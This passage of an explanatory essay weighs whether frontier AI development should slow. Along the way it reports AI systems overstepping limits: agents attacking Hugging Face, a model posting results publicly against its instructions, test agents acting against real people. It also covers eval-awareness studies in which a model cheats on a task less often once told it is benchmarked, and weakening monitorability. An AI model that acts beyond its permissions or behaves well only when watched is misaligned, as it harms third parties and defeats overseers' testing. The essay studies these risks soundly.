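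Stricter liability also has drawbacks. In the 1980s, uncertainty about what American courts would award made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among many others, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most injury cases also end in dismissal or settlement, so few of them establish what careful behaviour requires. Defenders of rapid development could add that outsiders share in AI's benefits as well as its harms. A company that helps cure a disease receives only part of the value, so in one respect it has too little reason to hurry. That is a good argument for rewarding companies for such benefits, but the reward would not make them install more safeguards.

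### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about its safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

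No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Pusateri may be right that the problem is general, but if so, market forces have not solved it at any major laboratory.

The suit asks for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

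80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. Courts can count violations in other ways, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he alleges.

Compensation for the damage itself would give OpenAI little reason to change. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. People found the attack alarming mainly because of what similar agents might do next time, and ordinary damages don't cover harm that never happened. Weil's punitive damages are meant for this situation. Bonta is instead arguing that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and are therefore a public nuisance. If he wins, a judge could order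 the company to change how it develops and tests models.

Such an order could do more for safety than the fine, but it would be a form of regulation, and Huang says no new regulation is necessary. The order could also come late, since Bonta announced his investigation in September, two months after the attack, and the case may take years. OpenAI will probably replace its models several times before it ends.

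Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, mainly over alleged harm to ChatGPT users and to victims of violence. The lawsuit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. These suits suggest that Zuckerberg is right to call the liability significant, but neither yet shows that it is large enough to change what companies do.

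### A race in which safety costs time

Competition could make companies careless even if each of them bore all the harm from its own disasters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

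A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth se. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

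se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. The model also has solutions for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster the formulas imply for some example values.

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
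|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team has more rivals to beat. The exception is when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only a weak team skimps on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

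In this model, information about capability can be dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader decides how careful to be based on how far ahead it is, so it takes large risks if a rival is close behind. Companies could still tell one another about their safeguards without revealing how close they are to the next AI model. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build.

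A lawsuit wouldn't help much in this model. Each team already values a disaster at zero, the worst possible outcome, and still accepts a high risk of one because it expects a rival to win otherwise. Zuckerberg says every laboratory has an incentive to move at a safe pace. That is also true in this race, but the incentive to beat a rival can outweigh it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. AI companies now sell competing models, and a company that comes second still has customers. If second place is nearly as good as first, companies have much less reason to take risks. The assumption becomes more realistic if one company might soon build a system so powerful that nobody could catch up.

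The model also assumes that safety slows development. Huang says companies can have both safety and speed, and he is partly right, since customers will pay for a more reliable model. But Altman, who supports pacing, wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have "significant costs". OpenAI's pause in training to improve its safeguards supports his point. The percentages in the table are still not a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies.

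Rivals may be able to escape such a race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes the hardest case, in which each company gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. Cooperation is easier if each company would rather hold back as long as the others do, because it then mainly needs assurance that they will. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all publicly supported a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that their companies may be in this easier position, although companies give up little by supporting a slowdown before it starts. Even in the harder case, companies that face the same choice repeatedly can keep to an agreement if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. Such an agreement is much less likely to hold if the first company to cheat wins the race permanently.

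### When one release is enough

Developers who care only about the common good can still cause too much harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone, and does so only if they judge that it will do more good than harm. Their judgements contain random errors, so a harmful action will happen if even one person mistakenly judges it beneficial.

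Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a model recklessly. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one reckless release is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 1 − 0.599, or about 40 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

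The 40 percent figure assumes that companies make mistakes independently. AI companies use similar tests and hire from one another, so they may misjudge the same model in the same way. If they always erred together, the chance of a reckless release would be 5 percent. The true figure for similar companies is probably between 5 and 40 percent. The calculation also assumes that one release is enough to do the harm. This is reasonable for a dangerous model with open weights, which nobody can recall, but less so for a product that its maker can withdraw.

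The overall risk depends most on the least careful developer. If nine of ten developers reduce their chance of a reckless release to 1 percent but the tenth has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one reckless release is still about 36 percent. Good practice at most companies therefore provides limited protection unless the last one adopts it too.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share evidence, defer to the group or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one of their examples, a sole decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but each of four people should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation above zero. A developer whose rivals have all held back a similar model should at least ask why. Huang's rule is the opposite, since each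 company would consult only its own judgement of its own product.

The same mathematics creates a problem for slowing research. If a beneficial slowdown needs all ten developers to agree, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the slowdown has a 40 percent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of blocking as the same problem in reverse. A slowdown that still works if one developer refuses avoids it, provided that developer can't do too much damage alone.

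### What companies have promised

If market forces and the race to the top were working well, we would expect companies to have made strong safety commitments and kept them. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks explaining how they would identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI's risks.

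Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and Nvidia 16. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

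Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied its peers' best provision on every criterion. Most companies could therefore have improved their frameworks by copying their peers, but the race to the top had not yet led them to do much of this. The frameworks were fairly new, though, and the gap may shrink.

These scores measure documents rather than conduct. A company may do more than it promises, or less, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the report its framework called for. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

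The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, grades companies' behaviour more broadly. In July 2026, its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform.

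No company scored above a D for preventing existential catastrophe in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the best grade seven months later was a C−. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The panel collected its evidence before the attack on Hugging Face.

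Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the company had presented itself as more careful than its competitors. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would be unable to do safety research at the frontier. It promised instead to publish a plan for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

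The race model supports part of this reasoning. Only the winner's precautions count in that model, so a careful team that drops out may let a careless one win. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer if it keeps competing, and any of its rivals could make the same argument. Its reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim that every laboratory can choose a safe pace for itself. Anthropic concluded that it could not promise to stop alone, even though it earned the highest marks for safety. It has not ruled out acting alone, however, and in November it announced a delay to its next training run.

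On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI to develop faster and others want it to slow down.

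Amodei responded to the substance of this criticism in his essay at the end of the month. He admitted that a leading company speeds up the field, and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, at a time when stopping could cost it most of its business.

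## Whether developers can know enough to be careful

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely depends on the company recognising the danger in time. Developers can test for the harms they expect and add safeguards against them. But even a sincere and wealthy developer may miss a harm it never thought to look for, or find it only after millions of people rely on the product.

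### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, an academic at Aston University in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to say which changes it needs. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One example in *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could not have predicted the car's larger effects on society with enough confidence to justify restricting it.

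Developers learn about a technology's effects late partly because a young technology is still changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the effects become evident only as people turn the technology into products, use them widely and fit them into social and economic life. This process also makes the technology harder to control. For example, after refiners began adding lead to petrol, carmakers designed engines that needed the higher-octane fuel, so removing the lead later meant changing both refineries and cars.

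People sometimes know enough to worry about a technology while it is still easy to change course, as they did with leaded petrol. The physician Alice Hamilton and other health experts warned about it in 1925, when it had been on sale for only two years, but the industry didn't want to change. *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) therefore goes too far in describing the dilemma as a trade-off that always exists between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence them.

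Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would be easy to notice and cheap to correct. For example, a country that isn't sure how much electricity it will need can build several small power stations instead of one huge one that takes ten years to finish, and cancel the last few if demand is lower than expected. He listed competition, long lead times and large scale among the things that make a technology inflexible, and frontier AI has at least competition and large scale.

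A hospital can follow this advice by keeping staff who can read scans without AI. A developer can follow it by keeping a model on its own computers rather than publishing the weights, so that it can still withdraw the model. But customers may quickly become attached to a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained so much that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, even though the model was little more than a year old.

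### Learning from release

OpenAI's main answer to uncertainty is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each how to make the next one safer. It did not always favour this policy, and in 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. In a later statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explained that it had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, for which it could only practise. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems that it could learn from.

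Release can reveal failures that testing misses because it involves many more uses. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 uses. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. If customers then use the model 100 million times a day, it will happen about 10,000 times on the first day. A trial of 100,000 uses would produce about ten failures, and the developer would almost certainly notice if it was watching for that kind of fault. So a small initial release can provide much of the information that a full release would, with a thousandth of the harm.

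In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Its tests had given good results, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some users may have followed bad advice, but most of the harm was small, and the fault was obvious to anyone who used the product.

OpenAI's latest statement of the policy, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), concerns a model that can work on a problem by itself for a very long time. OpenAI first let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that its tests had missed. In one case the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and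 trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

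In this case, OpenAI's caution depended on the model being in use. The case supports the company's conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI quickly took down the public posting, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This did no harm, but it might have if the model had posted something dangerous.

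The statement also came out during the Hugging Face affair, one day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. The agents involved were also in limited internal use, but this gave little protection because the developer wasn't monitoring them effectively and they could reach outsiders.

### Holding back until more is known

The other answer is to wait for better evidence. In September 1960 an American company applied for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide had injured about 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States.

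Releasing thalidomide and correcting the mistake later worked terribly, because the injuries appeared only months after a mother took the drug, doctors needed more time to identify the cause, and nobody could reverse the damage. Waiting worked for Americans, but they learned of the harm because people in other countries were taking the drug. If every country had waited without doing further tests, Kelsey would have known no more in 1961 than in 1960. A worldwide pause in AI could have the same problem. Researchers would still learn a lot from existing models, but they could not directly observe how a more capable one behaves.

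A simple example shows how the better policy depends on the size, visibility and reversibility of the harm. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it produces 10 units of benefit a year once everyone has adopted it. Otherwise it does 30 units of harm a year. People care about the next ten years, and the harm becomes obvious after one year of use. If adoption is reversible, they then give the technology up. If it is irreversible, whatever they have adopted goes on doing harm. Immediate full adoption of a reversible technology has an expected value of

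(0.8 × 10 × 10) − (0.2 × 30 × 1) = 74.

| Policy | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once | 74 | 20 |
| Adopt at one-tenth scale for a year, then decide | 72.2 | 66.8 |
| Wait a year, if waiting reveals the danger | 72 | 72 |
| Wait a year, then adopt fully, if only use reveals the danger | 66 | 18 |

With a reversible technology, immediate adoption is slightly better than the alternatives. With an irreversible one, waiting is best if it reveals the danger, and a small trial is by far the best if it doesn't. The results also depend on the size of the harm and how quickly people notice it. If the harm were 3 units a year instead of 30, immediate adoption would beat waiting by 74 to 72 even with an irreversible technology. If people took five years to notice the harm, immediate adoption of a reversible technology would be worth only 50.

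These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a tenth of the users is enough to reveal any harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters people, but less so for a harm that appears only when almost everyone uses a technology, such as a whole profession losing a skill.

### Economic models of learning about harm

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy grow faster but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors that adopt the technology may be unable to switch back. In their model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

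Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it can do is large and proportional to its productivity. A more powerful technology can do more damage, and most of its benefits lie in the future, so society loses relatively little by first finding out whether it is safe. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too soon. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but is generally not enough, because some sectors are more dangerous than others and should wait longer.

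Joshua Gans (2025) reaches a different conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He assumes that regulators learn which harms matter by watching people use AI. Delaying adoption therefore delays this knowledge as well as AI's benefits. Faster adoption lets regulators discover harms and respond to them sooner, so the need to learn is generally a reason to adopt AI faster. This reason is stronger if people can reverse adoption, as in the table, and weaker if a small trial, which doesn't expose everyone, would teach regulators nearly as much as widespread use.

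The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes both papers as studies of adoption while society learns about harms. Neither is about the speed of research. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a cautious society delays using it while research continues. The model therefore doesn't, on its own, support slowing AI research. Defenders of the caution argument can't use it to rule out slower research either, because it omits harms that begin in the laboratory.

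In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that is either good, in which case more of it is always better for society, or bad, in which case more is always worse. People learn which it is partly by scaling it up and partly by letting time pass. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up the technology, and can never scale it back down. "Scale" can mean how widely the developer deploys the technology or how far they develop it, so the model can apply to research.

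The developer cares less about harm than society does, or gains more than its share from success. Suppose it keeps all the gains but bears a tenth of the losses. If the next step has an even chance of producing a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, society loses 15 on average, but the developer gains 3 on average and will go ahead. The developer may also know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants.

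Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case result. The regulator forbids the developer to scale up the technology faster than the regulator would if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, and it adjusts this limit as evidence arrives. The developer can go slower at no charge. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. If the developer knows more and chooses to go slower, society gains, because evidence that worries a developer who underrates harm should worry everyone else even more.

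They also prove that, if there is a finite number of technology levels, only this policy both has that guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later. If the regulator had reason to replace the policy, a developer might change its behaviour now to get easier rules in future.

The theorem does not cover developers who are more timid than society would like, such as a vaccine maker that fears lawsuits but receives little of the value of preventing disease. A limit on how far the technology may advance can't make such a company move faster. The regulator also has to be able to measure that advance and stop it at the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, and they think AI may still be some way from needing one. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant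 harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows how quickly the evidence can change, though it doesn't prove them wrong about 2023, since a six-month pause would have ended long before it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that waiting can also give researchers time to make a dangerous technology safer. How much safer depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. Even if waiting doesn't make the technology safer, a regulator may want to wait for better evidence.

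### How well developers can test AI

The regulator's evidence about AI comes largely from tests, but an AI model may realise that someone is testing it and change its behaviour.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Monitoring a model after release could help make up for unreliable tests, but that is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had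 expected.

The 96 percent figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in that many runs. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. It would also help to know how often the model considers this possibility during ordinary work, because a model that flags every task as a possible test can't restrict its bad behaviour to real use.

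If a model can distinguish tests from real tasks and behaves differently in them, test results can be very misleading. For example, a model might always behave well when it classifies a task as a test and misbehave 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it classifies 96 percent of tests and 20 percent of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in 0.4 percent of tests and 8 percent of real tasks, so the developer would underestimate its rate of misbehavior by a factor of 20.

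So far the evidence about real models is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the reverse of what one would fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large one, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. This suggests that some models fail tests because they misunderstand what the testers want. The results are reassuring about those six models, but a test that makes a model look worse than it is is still inaccurate, and developers can't assume that tests of the next model will err in the same direction.

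Testers worry that models will behave better when they know they are being tested, and a small experiment found this in one of Anthropic's models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line told the model something about what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

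Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models, using tools that partly reveal their internal states. Its reviewers judged that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives these figures and complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Sudden changes would be a problem for iterative deployment, which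 works best if each model resembles the one before.

Testers can improve their methods. AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often with it than with an existing tool. But when AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, it couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew about the test. It had also tested only a limited number of scenarios.

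More realistic tests can be more dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, had begun to monitor tests as they ran, and could resume most of its work. During the pause, the British government had less evidence about the abilities that worried it most.

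### The burden of proof

When nobody can show whether a technology is safe, the decision depends on who has to provide the evidence. The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle. Its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, but it doesn't specify how much to do. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The 2023 pause letter took a similar position, asking developers to build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo).

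The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including delay. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may protect some patients from side effects, but others may die without it. If the regulator has to avoid every possible serious harm, they can neither approve the drug nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to AI, it would forbid both releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon and withholding one that might help someone find a vaccine.

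This objection is strong against a rule that forbids all risk, but weaker against one that forbids only particular kinds. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. If people can't estimate the chance of the worst outcomes, it can make sense to avoid the course whose worst outcome is by far the most terrible, depending on what they would have to give up. Human extinction is worse than a two-year delay to a vaccine, even though the delay may kill many people. The principle is less helpful if delay could also lead to catastrophe, for example by leaving the world without a defence against a pandemic. People then have to compare probabilities, even if their estimates are rough.

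In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. To restrict a technology, critics would have to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. The early commercial internet developed largely in this way, and a regulator in 1995 could hardly have foreseen its benefits well enough to approve its uses one by one.

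Thierer makes an exception to permissionless innovation for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But as Collingridge pointed out, people often can't show that a harm is highly probable until it has begun. By then an irreversible catastrophe may be too late to stop. Permissionless innovation is a good rule for most software because mistakes in software tend to be small, visible and reversible, but people dispute whether this is true of frontier AI.

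The choice of default matters more when tests are poor. A model that behaves well in a test may only have recognised that it was being tested. If developers must prove that a model is safe, they may therefore be unable to release anything much more capable until someone invents better methods. If critics must prove that it is dangerous, the same weakness lets development continue. Drug regulators avoid both extremes by requiring evidence in stages. A company tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then usually thousands, and has to justify each step with results from the one before. AI developers could widen access to a new model in much the same way. But a drug trial mainly endangers people who have agreed to take part, whereas nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

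## When slowing lowers the risk and when it does not

Collecting evidence in stages delays a technology. Whether the delay makes a catastrophe less likely depends on where the danger comes from and what people do while they wait. Economists and philosophers who have modelled whether to delay reach very different conclusions, mainly because they assume different things about how much safety research achieves and whose lives count.

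### Risk per month and risk per advance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A town below a weak dam faces a state risk, because the dam is more likely to fail the longer it goes unrepaired. A patient who needs an operation faces a step risk, which may be the same whether the surgeon operates this month or next.

AI can carry both risks that continue over time and risks that come with each new step. Each month that a company runs a model of a given ability, the model may escape or a criminal may misuse it. Training a stronger model is a new step, because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

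A hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. If H now stands for the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

As an invented example, suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month, development takes 18 months, and the steps add 0.30 however long they take. The total hazard is 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, which gives a 38 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if development takes half or twice as long.

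| Schedule | State hazard | Step hazard | Total (H) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, nothing extra learned | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 18 months | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 36 months, nothing extra learned | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 36 months, all hazard halved | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 28% |

If people learn nothing in the extra time, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. Delay helps through what people learn or build in that time, such as better ways to monitor models or more secure hospital computers. In this example, the extra 18 months are worthwhile only if they reduce the total hazard by more than 27 percent. The last row overstates the benefit of delay because it assumes that the hazard is halved from the first day, whereas research takes time to produce results.

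### Gan's model of a laboratory

Gan's model, which the previous section mentioned only briefly, includes safety research in this calculation. A leading laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Its monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is its stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones. Safety productivity determines how quickly S grows, and nobody has measured it.

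Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's forecasters. They estimate that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of catastrophe during those months at 75 percent, and think that a system of outside risk assessment with legal limits would reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan treats this system as a year-long pause and calculates that, to produce that reduction, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

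A regulator in the model wants the monthly hazard never to exceed about 0.049 and no advance to arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes the laboratory. Without safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the hazard limit, so the laboratory has to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, no policy can meet both requirements.

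Gan's main policy is "learn-then-replay". The laboratory stops capability research for a year and devotes all its computing power to safety. It then repeats the original 18 months of development at the original speed. The laboratory's computing power quadruples during the year, so capability research that would have used half of it now uses an eighth. The rest can go to safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the judgments imply. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including everything in the first 30 months. If the regulator is sure that safety research is as productive as the judgments imply, seven and a half months of learning is enough.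 Customers then lose only 4.1 percent, and the risk is again 8 percent.

These results depend on judgments rather than measurements. Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger, including Samotsvety Forecasting's 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from 25, 10 or 5 percent gives the same productivity thresholds, but only because Gan lowers the limit on monthly hazard in proportion. The estimate of safety productivity is less reliable because it depends on the forecasters' guess about how well their own proposal would work. The model can show how much a laboratory could gain if that guess is roughly right, but not whether safety research is productive.

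Gan also assumes that the laboratory's computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules are. A company with no customers for two and a half years would find it hard to pay for that growth.

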